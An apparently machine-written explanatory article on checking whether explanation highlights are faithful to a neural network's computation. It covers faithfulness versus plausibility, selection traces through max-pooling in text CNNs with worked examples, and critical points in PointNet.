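# Checking whether the inputs an explanation highlights actually drove a neural network's output

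## What it means for an input to have driven an output

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a label or a score, through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which are the constants in that arithmetic. A large network has billions of weights, so a person who sees an output usually cannot tell which parts of the input produced it. An explanation method scores or selects the parts that were supposedly responsible. On text it typically highlights words, and on an image it typically draws a heatmap that highlights the pixels or regions with high scores. Either kind of highlight is a claim about the network's computation, and the claim may be false, so researchers have looked for ways to check highlights against the computation itself.

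In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine, an older kind of model than a neural network, to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It sorted 94% of unseen posts correctly. Their explanation method, LIME, blanks out different combinations of words in a post, records the model's score each time, and fits a linear formula to the results, with one weight for each word. For one post, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier could classify posts accurately by using words from message headers.

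In the standard image example, a network correctly labels a photograph "horse", but the heatmap highlights a watermark in the corner that happened to appear in the training photographs of one class. The example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do sums but was in fact responding to its master's cues. A later experiment, in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), found the same effect with a method that produces a range of heatmaps instead of one. The watermark still scored high in a deliberately cautious version that keeps only the relevance shared by nearly all the heatmaps.

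### Faithfulness and plausibility

Both highlights look absurd, and in both cases the researchers blamed the model rather than the explanation. They could not have told which was at fault from the highlights' appearance alone. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of methods for language models, point out that an odd highlight has two possible causes. Suppose an explanation of a film-review classifier highlights "the" and "a" but not "awesome". The classifier may really depend on "the" and "a", or it may depend on "awesome" and the explanation is wrong.

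In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two easily confused properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would find it plausible. If people were asked which words they would rely on themselves, and their answers were presented as the explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have no connection with the model.

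Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation, because people who already understood the model would not need one. The test also should not compare the highlighted inputs with those that should have mattered, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, even though its highlights would not show which inputs drove the model's output.

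*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared several ways of using explanations during training to steer models away from shortcuts, such as a telltale mark in the data. The training objectives that produced the most plausible highlights were mostly not the ones that most reduced the models' reliance on the shortcut.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be strictly faithful, since a summary of a computation always leaves something out. They would rather measure faithfulness by degree than label explanations faithful or unfaithful. This seems right for a heatmap that ranks every pixel of an image, but it applies much less well to a narrow statement such as "this word had no effect on this output", which can simply be true.

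### Black-box and white-box checks

A black-box check uses only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, a researcher can remove a highlighted word, run the model again, and see whether the score changes. A white-box check reads or changes something inside the model, such as the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input) or the gradients (the rates at which the output changes as other numbers change). Black-box checks work even on a model behind a company's web interface, where outsiders cannot see the weights.

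Tests that compare only inputs and outputs also cannot, even in principle, distinguish two models that always give the same outputs by different steps. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests in the literature assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, pointing out that different sorting algorithms return identical lists by entirely different steps. A white-box check, which looks inside the model, could tell such cases apart, but finding information inside a model does not show that the model used it. For example, language models carry information about grammatical tense and number in their activations even on tasks where neither is relevant to the answer.

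### Four claims that a highlight can stand for

Before anyone can check a highlight, someone has to decide what it asserts. The highlight does not settle this by itself, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One reader may take a set of marked words to mean that the prediction depends on them, and another may take it to mean that they are enough to support the prediction. At least four readings are common:

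- Contribution: the input took part in producing this particular output.
- Dependence: changing the input, and nothing else, would change the output.
- Sufficiency: the input is enough by itself to give the same output.
- Average effect: the input matters on average over many similar inputs.

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy model that shows how far these can diverge. The model scores film reviews from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), using only the first rule that fits, in this order: "very good" gives 0.9, "nice" gives 0.7, "good" gives 0.6, and a review with none of these gets 0. It therefore returns 0.7 for the sentence "The movie was good, it was actually nice". The four claims hold or fail for "good" and "nice" as follows.

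| Claim | Check | "nice" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Did the word trigger the rule that set the score? | Yes | No |
| Dependence | Remove the word and keep the rest | Score falls from 0.7 to 0.6 | Score stays at 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Keep the word and remove the rest | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average effect | Average the rise in score as the word joins the others, in every order | 0.4 | 0.3 |

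The last row is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that many explanation methods compute or approximate. To calculate it, we add the words to an empty review one at a time. If "good" goes in first, it raises the score by 0.6, and "nice" then adds 0.1. If "nice" goes in first, it adds 0.7, and "good" then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.3 for "good" and 0.4 for "nice", which add up to the model's score of 0.7.

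Camburu and colleagues call this kind of explanation additive. It gives each word a number, and the numbers add up to roughly the model's output. A selective explanation instead names a small set of words that alone give nearly the same output, and on this sentence the set they intend is just "nice". So the additive explanation gives "good" almost half the credit for a score that the model reached without using it. That credit is calculated correctly, and it reflects that the model would have used "good" if "nice" had been absent. The additive explanation describes the model's behaviour on the sentence and close variants of it, while the selective explanation describes its behaviour on the sentence alone.

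Additive scores can also rank a word the model ignored above one it used. On "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the model returns 0.9 because of "very good". The additive scores are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very", so "nice" scores three times as high as "very" even though the model did not use it. Camburu and colleagues concede that selective explanations have a weakness too, since a model may draw on all of its input, in which case no small set of inputs explains the output.

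Whether an input drove an output also depends on what counts as the same output. Suppose a user cares only whether the first review is positive, meaning a score above 0.5. Then "nice" alone is sufficient, and so is "good" alone, but the verdict depends on neither, because if either word is removed, the other still keeps the score above 0.5. Even the word that set the score therefore fails the dependence test. Recent studies measure the two properties separately, usually calling them necessity and sufficiency. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) defines a separate probability for each in explanations of time series, and *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies both tests to the reasons that language models give for their own answers.

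### Proving no effect, and measuring some

The toy model also shows that we can sometimes prove from a model's rules that an input had no effect, without choosing a particular replacement for it. The first sentence contains "nice" and does not contain "very good", so the rule for "nice" fires. The same rule would fire if any other single word replaced "good", so "good" had no effect on the output. This proof holds the rest of the sentence fixed. If "nice" were also removed, "good" would matter a great deal.

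How much "nice" mattered depends on the comparison. It was worth 0.1 compared with the same sentence without the word, 0.7 compared with an empty review, and 0.4 on average over orders. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out more generally that no method of scoring inputs is free of assumptions, because every score depends on a reference to compare the real input with. For an image, the reference might be a black picture, a blurred copy, or the average of the training set. They regard such hidden choices as a main reason why methods disagree. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

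*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation's faithfulness relative to a stated family of input changes and a stated tolerance. The explanation's scores must predict, within that tolerance, how those changes affect the output. The changes must also be of a kind that occurred in the model's training, since its response to an input unlike any in its training data may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

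Some real networks contain steps that allow the same kind of proof, even though the networks are not lists of rules. If a layer keeps only the largest of many numbers, an input that fed only into the others contributed nothing to later steps. Camburu and colleagues used words that provably had no effect to test explanation methods.

### Doctors and lenders

A doctor may look at a heatmap to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, such as the lung rather than a label at the edge of the X-ray. If the heatmap is unfaithful, the doctor relies on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons. Clinicians' confidence is a poor safeguard against this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies. Of the 33 assessments of trust, 24 found that explanations raised it, but explanations did not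 reliably improve decisions. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Such studies measure the doctors and not the faithfulness of the heatmaps, so they cannot show whether a heatmap that didn't help was unfaithful or was faithful but unnecessary.

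Lenders can be legally required to give faithful explanations. A US creditor that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, and official guidance in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* requires that they "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor must name a factor it used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The rule thus puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, and its wording is closest to a claim of contribution. European law goes further. In a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people must be able to understand which of their data an automated decision used, and how. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may also be appropriate to tell them how far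 different data would have changed the result, which is a claim of dependence.

The choice between claims can determine what an applicant learns. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks the reasons by Shapley value. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value gives each of the first two factors 2 points, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would have lowered the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to look for it. Ranking factors by the effect of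 changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one doesn't lower the score, so neither would count in the ranking.

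## Tracing which inputs a max-pooling layer selected

Some text classifiers contain a max-pooling layer, which discards most of what the network has computed about a text. Recording what this layer keeps shows which words could have contributed to the output. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, analysed a common network of this kind with a single layer of word filters. It is far smaller than a modern language model, and a reader can follow every step on paper.

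### A text network with one layer of filters

The network first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers (50 in these experiments). It then slides a window of l words along the text. A filter is a list of weights as long as the embeddings in one window joined end to end. To score a window on a filter, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A text of n words has n − l + 1 windows, and each gets a score on every filter.

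Next comes global max pooling. For each filter, the network keeps the highest score found anywhere in the text and drops all the others. A function called ReLU replaces the kept number with 0 if it is negative. A linear layer then multiplies the kept numbers by a table of weights, W, to give each class a score, and the softmax function converts the class scores into probabilities. In symbols, close to those of Jacovi and colleagues:

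```
u_i  = (w_i, ..., w_{i+l-1})         the window that starts at word i
F_ij = <u_i, f_j>                    the score of window i on filter j
p_j  = ReLU( max over i of F_ij )    the number that filter j passes on
o    = softmax( W p )                the probability of each class
```

A window's score is a sum, so it splits exactly into one share for each word. A filter of width two has two slots, and every word has a separate score for each slot. A filter may also add a constant, called a bias, to every window's score. Because this constant is the same for all windows, it cannot affect which window max-pooling selects.

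Jacovi and colleagues trained such networks to classify reviews of films, electronics and businesses as positive or negative. The networks had 10 or 50 filters, with windows of two to four words.

### The selection trace and its proof

A selection trace records which window supplied each maximum and follows it back to the words. It takes one run of the network and access to the window scores, so it is a white-box check:

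1. Run the network on the text and store every window's score on every filter.
2. For each filter, note the position of the window with the highest score.
3. Collect the winning windows of all filters into one set, the selected set.
4. Mark every word position that lies inside at least one winning window.
5. List the positions left unmarked.

The words on that final list contributed nothing to the output. To see why, let M_j be the highest score of filter j on the original text, and suppose that somebody alters the text. The output stays the same if the alteration

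- leaves the winning windows intact, so that each still occurs with the same words in it, and
- lifts no other window above M_j on any filter j, counting any new windows that the alteration creates.

With the winning windows intact, a window still scores M_j on filter j. No other window scores higher, so the filter's maximum is still M_j. The same is true of every filter, so p does not change. The layers after pooling use only p, so the network's output does not change either.

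An unmarked word contributed only to scores that the max-pooling layer discarded. Replacing those scores with any others that the layer would also discard would leave the output exactly the same. The word therefore contributed nothing to the output, but the output could still depend on it, because a different word in its place might produce a score that the layer selects.

The proof doesn't depend on what follows the pooling layer, so it also covers networks with further layers there. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, 2020) traces the selected inputs in networks that have hidden layers between the pooling and the output. More layers before the pooling can make it harder to trace a selected position back to specific inputs, because each position may already carry information from much of the text.

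The condition on other windows is exact for the pooled numbers whenever M_j is positive. If the winners stay in place and one new score exceeds M_j, p_j must rise. The class probabilities might still stay the same, for instance if W gives filter j the same weight for every class.

### A worked example

For example, a hypothetical network with two filters processes the sentence "dull plot but superb acting" two words at a time. Filter A responds to negative phrases and filter B to positive ones. The positive score is B's maximum minus A's maximum.

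| Window | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| dull plot | 1.8 (highest) | 0.1 |
| plot but | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| but superb | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| superb acting | 0.1 | 2.4 (highest) |

The positive score is 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6. Max-pooling selected "dull plot" for A and "superb acting" for B. These phrases include every word except "but", so "but" had no effect on the score.

The slot scores behind these figures let us try out changes to the sentence. A dash means the word never occupies that slot.

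| Word | A, first slot | A, second slot | B, first slot | B, second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1.5 | – | −0.3 | – |
| plot | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| but | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| superb | 0.0 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| acting | – | 0.1 | – | 0.8 |

For example, "but superb" scores −0.6 + 1.5 = 0.9 on B. We can remove "but" in three ways. Masking replaces its embedding with zeros and leaves the other words where they are. Deletion takes the word out, so "plot" and "superb" become neighbours. Replacement puts another word in its place, here "brilliant", which scores 1.4 in B's first slot, 1.2 in its second, and zero in both slots of A.

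| Change to "but" | New scores on B | B's maximum | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Mask with zeros | "plot" + gap 1.1; gap + "superb" 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Delete | "plot superb" 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Replace with "brilliant" | "plot brilliant" 2.3; "brilliant superb" 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

A's maximum is 1.8 in every row. Only the masking met both conditions of the proof. Deletion created the window "plot superb", which scored higher than the window selected before, so a researcher who relied on deletion would report that "but" had lowered the score by 0.2. That is correct as a comparison of the two sentences, but it is wrong as an account of how the network reached 0.6 on the first, because the network never scored "plot superb" there.

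Replacing "but" with another word leaves the output at 0.6 as long as the new word scores no more than 0.9 in B's first slot, 1.3 in B's second, 2.1 in A's first and 1.5 in A's second. "Brilliant" exceeds only the first of these limits. A program could check every word in the vocabulary against these limits and list those that would have changed the output.

Masking keeps the neighbours apart, but it can still change which window wins. Suppose that "superb" scored 2.6 in B's second slot instead of 1.5. "But superb" would then score 2.0 and still lose to 2.4, so "but" would still lie outside every winning window. With "but" masked, the window would score 2.6 and win, and the positive score would rise to 0.8, because the negative score of "but" had been keeping that window below the maximum. The output would therefore depend on "but", even though no part of the pooled numbers came from it.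 When a masking test disagrees with a selection trace, checking the window scores after masking will show whether a new window has won.

### Overlaps, widths, ties and padding

Jacovi and colleagues show the winning windows of a small trained network with ten three-word filters for two reviews of electronic products. One review, which the network classed as positive, reads "my ___ fits perfectly. very well made. nice looking and offers good protection", where the blank stands for a word outside the network's vocabulary. The ten winning windows cover everything except "made", "nice" and the full stop between them. "Nice" therefore contributed nothing to the positive classification, which few people would guess from reading the review. In the other review, a longer complaint about a product, 8 of the 22 words and word fragments fall outside the winning windows and so contributed nothing, including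 all of the final remark that the product is taking up space.

The first of these two reviews also shows why a trace must follow positions rather than words. It contains two full stops, one in four winning windows and the other in none, so saying that "the full stop" did or did not contribute would be wrong for one of them.

Windows overlap, so with three-word windows a word in the middle of a text belongs to three of them. It had no effect only if max-pooling selected none of the three on any filter. In the worked example, max-pooling selected "dull plot" though not "plot but", so "plot" stays in the selected set. Max-pooling can also select the same window on several filters, as it did on two filters in the first review with "very well" and the full stop before it. Such repeats don't change the list of words with no effect, but Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze object that Jacovi and colleagues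 ignore them when they score windows.

Many networks use windows of several widths and join the pooled numbers into one vector. A word then has no effect only if it lies outside the winning windows of every width, which limits how often the check finds such a word. Ten filters that each span three words can select at most 30 words, so any longer text must contain words with no effect. But 50 filters at each of the widths two, three and four can select up to 450 words, and may well select every word in a short review.

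Ties are harder to handle. If a reviewer writes "superb acting" twice and both windows get the same highest score, removing either one leaves the pooled value unchanged, but removing both changes it. A program that records only the first position will list the second "superb acting" among the words with no effect, even though the first has no effect either while the second remains. It is safer to add every tied window to the selected set. The words outside that set then have no effect on the pooled value as long as at least one tied window remains.

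ReLU can also make a trace misleading. If all of a filter's scores are negative, the filter outputs 0 whichever window scored highest. Some networks, including the one that Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze describe, apply ReLU before taking the maximum. The pooled values are the same, but all of such a filter's windows then tie at 0, and a program will typically report the first window in the text as the winner. A trace should leave these filters out and instead record that they stay at 0 as long as no window scores above 0.

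Networks also need padding, or filler positions at the ends of a text, and max-pooling can select windows that contain it. On the first of the two product reviews, the winner for one filter was two padding positions followed by "my", and the padding supplied 2.35 of its score of 2.51. An explanation that dropped the padding and highlighted "my" would credit the word for a score it barely affected. Software often pads short texts to match the longest text it is processing at the same time. Where padding has scores of its own, extra padding may produce new winners, so anyone who compares two versions of a sentence should keep the padding the same.

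### Gradients and relevance rules at a maximum

Several standard explanation methods automatically trace the inputs that max-pooling selected. The gradient of a maximum is 1 for the largest input and 0 for all the others, since slightly changing a smaller one doesn't change the maximum. In the worked example, the gradient of the positive score is +1 for "superb acting" on filter B, −1 for "dull plot" on filter A, and 0 for the six other combinations of window and filter. The gradient for "but" is therefore zero, because the word is in neither selected window.

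Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of methods that distribute the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each input has a share. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) applied it to a text network with max pooling, using a winner-take-all rule that gives all the relevance of a pooled number to the winning position. In the example, B's 2.4 goes to "superb" (1.6) and "acting" (0.8), while A's −1.8 goes to "dull" (−1.5) and "plot" (−0.3). The shares add up to 0.6, and "but" gets none. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) puts gradients and a large group of relevance rules into one mathematical framework, as routes that run backwards from the output. In this framework also, a route that reaches a max-pooling layer always continues to the highest-scoring position.

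*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a recommended alternative that divides the relevance among all positions in proportion to their scores. Filter B's four scores add up to 3.7, so "but superb" receives 0.9/3.7 of the relevance and "plot but" receives 0.3/3.7. Together, the two windows that contain "but" receive about a third of the relevance, although neither supplied the maximum.

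The proportional rule is meant to keep explanations continuous. When two windows score 2.40 and 2.39, a tiny change to the input can reverse their order. Winner-take-all then moves all the credit from one phrase to another, although the output has hardly changed. A reader who wants a stable picture of what the network responds to may therefore prefer the proportional rule, but it gives a false account of which words contributed to this output.

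An input can have a zero gradient and still affect the output. Suppose a unit adds up evidence and caps the total at 1, and the word "superb" supplies all of the evidence, with a value of 3. Lowering that value slightly, to 2.9, leaves the unit's output at 1, so the gradient is zero, but removing the word drops the output to 0. The gradient is zero because the unit is saturated, meaning that the total is already well above the cap. Similarly, when a network with a softmax output is almost certain of a class, the gradients of that class's probability are close to zero for every word, including those that made the network certain.

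The selection trace explains the zero for "but". The word fed only into scores that max-pooling did not select, and the trace also shows how far those scores were below the maximum. "But superb" scored 0.9 on B against a maximum of 2.4, so its score could have risen by 1.5 without any effect. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so someone who finds a zero gradient should check which step of the network produced it before concluding that the input did nothing.

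### Critical points in PointNet

The same reasoning applies to networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. A point cloud is an unordered set of points in space, such as a laser scanner produces. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, built a network that takes such a set and names the object, for example a chair or an aeroplane. In its plain version, a small network h turns the coordinates of each point, separately from all other points, into K numbers. A max-pooling layer keeps the highest value of each of the K numbers across the points, and a further network γ turns the K maxima into a classification:

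```
f(S) = γ( max over x in S of h(x) )
```

Qi and colleagues prove that for every point cloud S there are two sets, C and N, such that f(T) = f(S) for every point cloud T that contains all of C and lies entirely within N. They also prove that C has at most K points. C can be built by picking, for each of the K numbers, a point in S that attains the maximum. N can be the set of all positions in space where none of the K values exceeds its maximum over S. Because T contains C, it reaches every maximum, and because it lies within N, it exceeds none of them, so the network computes the same K numbers for T as for S.

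The points in C are the critical points, and N is the upper-bound shape. C corresponds to the windows that max pooling selected in the text network, and N contains every point that could be added without changing any maximum. In Qi and colleagues' pictures, the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton. To draw N, they passed every position in a cube around the object through h and kept those whose outputs exceeded no maximum.

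One practical lesson from the text network is reversed here, because deleting any number of non-critical points is always safe but moving a point to a supposedly neutral place is not. Each point passes through h alone, as if the window were one word wide, and the points have no order, so deleting one creates no new neighbours. Some explanation methods for point clouds move a point to the centre of the object and assume it has no influence there. The theorem supports this only if the centre lies within the upper-bound shape, which anyone with access to the network can check by computing h at the centre.

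The guarantee is also limited to point clouds that lie between C and N, and does not consider deliberate changes such as rotating the object, as Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*. The theorem no longer applies once the critical points themselves move.

PointNet normally receives 1,024 points and has K = 1,024, so the theorem's limit of K critical points allows every point to be critical. The theorem also does not cover cases where some critical points are missing. *Learning to Sample* (2018) tried reducing point clouds to the critical points that supplied the most maxima, and found that this worked only for small reductions. Still, losing critical points may do little harm. Deleting half of the points will usually remove some critical ones, yet when Qi and colleagues did this, the accuracy of the plain version fell by only 2.4%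 or 3.8%, depending on how they sampled the points. When a winning point disappears, the maximum falls only to the next-highest value, which on a densely sampled surface often comes from a nearby point.

Removing the points that support the correct answer can do much more damage than removing points at random. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) estimated how much the correct class's score would fall if the runner-up replaced each point that max-pooling had selected. They removed the point with the largest estimated loss, then repeated the calculation for the remaining points. Removing 100 points this way lowered PointNet's accuracy from 89.2% to 69.3%, although the same network withstood the random removal of fewer than 200 points.

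Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, distinguished a point's actual contribution from its potential to contribute. They proposed a score that adds up the sizes of a point's features before the pooling, so that points the pooling did not select also receive a rank. To test it, they removed between 10% and 90% of the points, starting with the highest ranked, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area means that removing the top-ranked points did more damage. Their score reached 39.2 on PointNet, against 64.1 for critical points and 68.7 for random removal. A list of critical points is thus a poor guide to the effect of removing many points, because it does not rank the unselected points, many of which are selected once the critical points are gone. The list can still be a correct record of which points contributed to the original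 output.

### Alignment networks and the limits of the theorem

The full PointNet adds two alignment networks to the plain version, both before the final pooling. They are meant to make the classification less sensitive to how the object is turned. Each computes a matrix from the whole point cloud. PointNet multiplies the coordinates of every point by one matrix and, a few layers later, the features of every point by the other. Each alignment network is itself a small PointNet with its own max-pooling layer, 1,024 numbers wide.

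This breaks the theorem's main assumption, which is that h(x) depends only on the point x. If a point supplies no maximum in the final pooling layer but does supply one in an alignment network, deleting it can change that network's matrix and, with it, the features of every other point. So the points selected by the final layer do not determine the output by themselves. Levi and Gilboa state the assumption that h(x) depends only on x in their proof that points outside the critical set have zero gradient. They give PointNet as the case that satisfies it, but only the plain version does.

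Zhang and colleagues' claim that the output changes if and only if the removed point is critical needs two qualifications. Removing a critical point may change nothing, for instance if another point ties with it, and removing a non-critical point may change the output of the network they actually attacked, because it had alignment networks.

The trace is easy to repair by recording which points supplied the maxima in all three max-pooling layers, and counting a point as having no effect only if it supplied none of them. Deleting such a point doesn't change the first alignment network's maxima, so the first matrix and the transformed coordinates of the remaining points stay the same. The second alignment network then has the same maxima and produces the same matrix, so the final layer's maxima are also unchanged. The result is as exact as in the plain version, but the selected set is larger,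 with up to 3,072 points instead of 1,024, and fewer points can be proved to have had no effect. An added point counts as having no effect only if it exceeds no maximum in any of the three layers.

Copies of existing points still don't change the output in either version, because a copy can only tie with the original, in the alignment networks as well as in the final layer. Qi and colleagues relied on this when they turned images of handwritten digits into sets of 256 points. If an image gave too few points, they repeated one of them, and it didn't matter which one.

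Someone who wants the simplest possible trace can also leave out the two alignment networks, which lowers accuracy slightly. On a standard dataset of 40 object types, Qi and colleagues measured 87.1% accuracy without them and 89.2% with both. *Irregularly Tabulated MLP for Fast Point Feature Embedding* (2020) reported a smaller gain, from 86.2% to 87.4% with the first network and no further improvement with the second.

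Researchers who prove properties of these networks have also had to choose whether to include alignment. In *3DVerifier*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) note that the earlier verification program by Lorenz and colleagues could handle only the version without it. In the full network, the alignment matrix and the features it multiplies both vary with the input, which makes the possible outputs harder to bound.

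## What being selected does and does not show

A selection trace proves that the words outside the winning windows contributed nothing to the output, but the words inside them are only candidates, and some may hardly have affected it. Max-pooling returns a highest score for every filter whatever the text contains, so even a filter that responds to complaints has a winning window in a review without any complaints.

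### Windows that win by default

In the small network that classified "my ___ fits perfectly" as positive, six of the ten filters count towards the negative class. One of them selected "good protection", with a score of 2.11, and another selected "fits perfectly", with a score of 2.10, because the review contained nothing more negative. Three of the four positive filters selected windows that scored between 4.12 and 5.78. Jacovi and colleagues call a selected window accidental if it was chosen only because no other window scored higher, and deliberate if its filter gave it a high score.

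To draw the line between the two, they first assigned each filter to a class, the one for which it has the largest output weight in W. They then ran the network on a set of texts and noted, for each text, the filter's pooled value and whether the network predicted the filter's class. The purity of a threshold is the share of such matches among the texts in which the pooled value reaches the threshold:

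```
                number of texts with p_f >= t and prediction = class of f
purity(f, t) =  ---------------------------------------------------------
                number of texts with p_f >= t
```

For example, if filter B reached 1.0 in 400 texts and the network classified 300 of those as positive, a threshold of 1.0 would have a purity of 0.75. Jacovi and colleagues gave each filter the lowest threshold with a purity of 0.75 and set every pooled value below its threshold to 0. On about 10,000 short extracts from film reviews, this discarded roughly 44% of the pooled values, yet accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so the network evidently did not need it. Results were similar on electronics reviews.

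Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze object that accidental windows still influence the decision. They are right arithmetically, because even a pooled value of 0.3 is multiplied by its weight and added to the class scores. The experiment measured accuracy over a whole dataset, and if accuracy rose, some predictions must have changed. Purity also measures how often a high value coincides with a prediction rather than how much the value contributes to it. The 44% therefore describes what the network could do without on average, and an accidental window may still have changed the prediction for a particular review.

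Results on a test set can also be a poor guide to other inputs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) describes a classifier with sixteen blocks of input. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its decisions on the test inputs, but fifteen were needed to preserve its decisions on every permitted combination of values.

### Counting wins and weighing them

Counting how many filters selected each word can be a misleading way to rank the words. Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, made this count for film reviews that a sentiment network with one-word windows had misclassified. In "it is also stupider", a "near majority share" of the filters selected "is", although that word doesn't indicate whether the film is good. In another review, almost none selected "disintegration", although it was one of the more informative words. Madasu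 and Rao concluded that max-pooling selects features rather arbitrarily.

Counting the filters a word wins ignores how much each win adds to a class score. A word that wins twenty filters, each with a score of 0.1 and an output weight of 0.2, adds only 0.4 to the class score. A word that wins a single filter with a score of 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5. So the count for "it is also stupider" cannot show whether "is" caused the error.

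In a network with one linear layer after the pooling, the right weighting is exact. To find how much a word contributed to the lead of class k over class c, before the softmax, we can take every filter whose winning window contains the word and multiply the word's slot score by the difference between the filter's two output weights:

```
share of word w  =  sum over filters j that selected a window with w:
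                    (W_kj - W_cj) * (slot score of w on filter j)
```

These shares, excluding those of filters that ReLU set to 0, add up to the whole lead, apart from any constant terms. The winner-take-all relevance rule gives the same shares for "dull plot but superb acting". If more layers follow the pooling, the shares are no longer exact, and a relevance rule has to estimate them.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze use such a rule, add up the relevance of all the filters that selected the same window, and subtract the window's average contribution to the other classes. They applied this method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. For "who was the star witness at the senate watergate hearings?", the network correctly predicted that the answer was a person. "Who" received a relevance of 0.51, "the" 0.11 and "was" 0.05. Max-pooling had also selected "senate",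 "witness", "watergate", "hearings" and "at", but none of these received more than 0.01.

Madasu and Rao also tried pooling the second-highest score, the third-highest and so on, instead of the highest. Accuracy varied with no clear pattern, and they took this as evidence that a high score does not indicate importance. But if they trained a separate network for each pooling rule, its filters could have adapted to that rule, and the result would be weak evidence about high scores in an ordinary network.

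A more direct test is to remove the filters with the most weight. Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, scored each filter by layer-wise relevance propagation and removed seven at a time. On short business reviews, accuracy fell to 59.7% without the seven most relevant filters, but stayed at 99.3% without seven random ones and at 99.5% without the seven least relevant. On a bank's reports about its customers, which averaged 2,635 words, removing the seven most relevant filters lowered accuracy only to 89.1%. The weights clearly distinguish filters that matter from those that don't. But removing a filter differs from removing the words it selected, because when those words are masked, the filter can select another window.

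### Runners-up

In the running example, the network classifies "dull plot but superb acting" as positive because its score of 0.6 is above 0. Filter A's maximum stays at 1.8 in all of the following changes.

| Change | Window that now wins on B | B's maximum | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "superb acting" | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Mask "acting" | "superb" + gap | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Mask "superb" | gap + "acting" | 0.8 | −1.0 |
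| Mask "superb acting" | "plot but" | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Set B's pooled value to 0 | – | 0 | −1.8 |

"Acting" supplied only a third of B's maximum, but masking it flips the class to negative because the sentence was positive by only 0.6. A word's share of the score therefore doesn't determine whether masking it changes the class.

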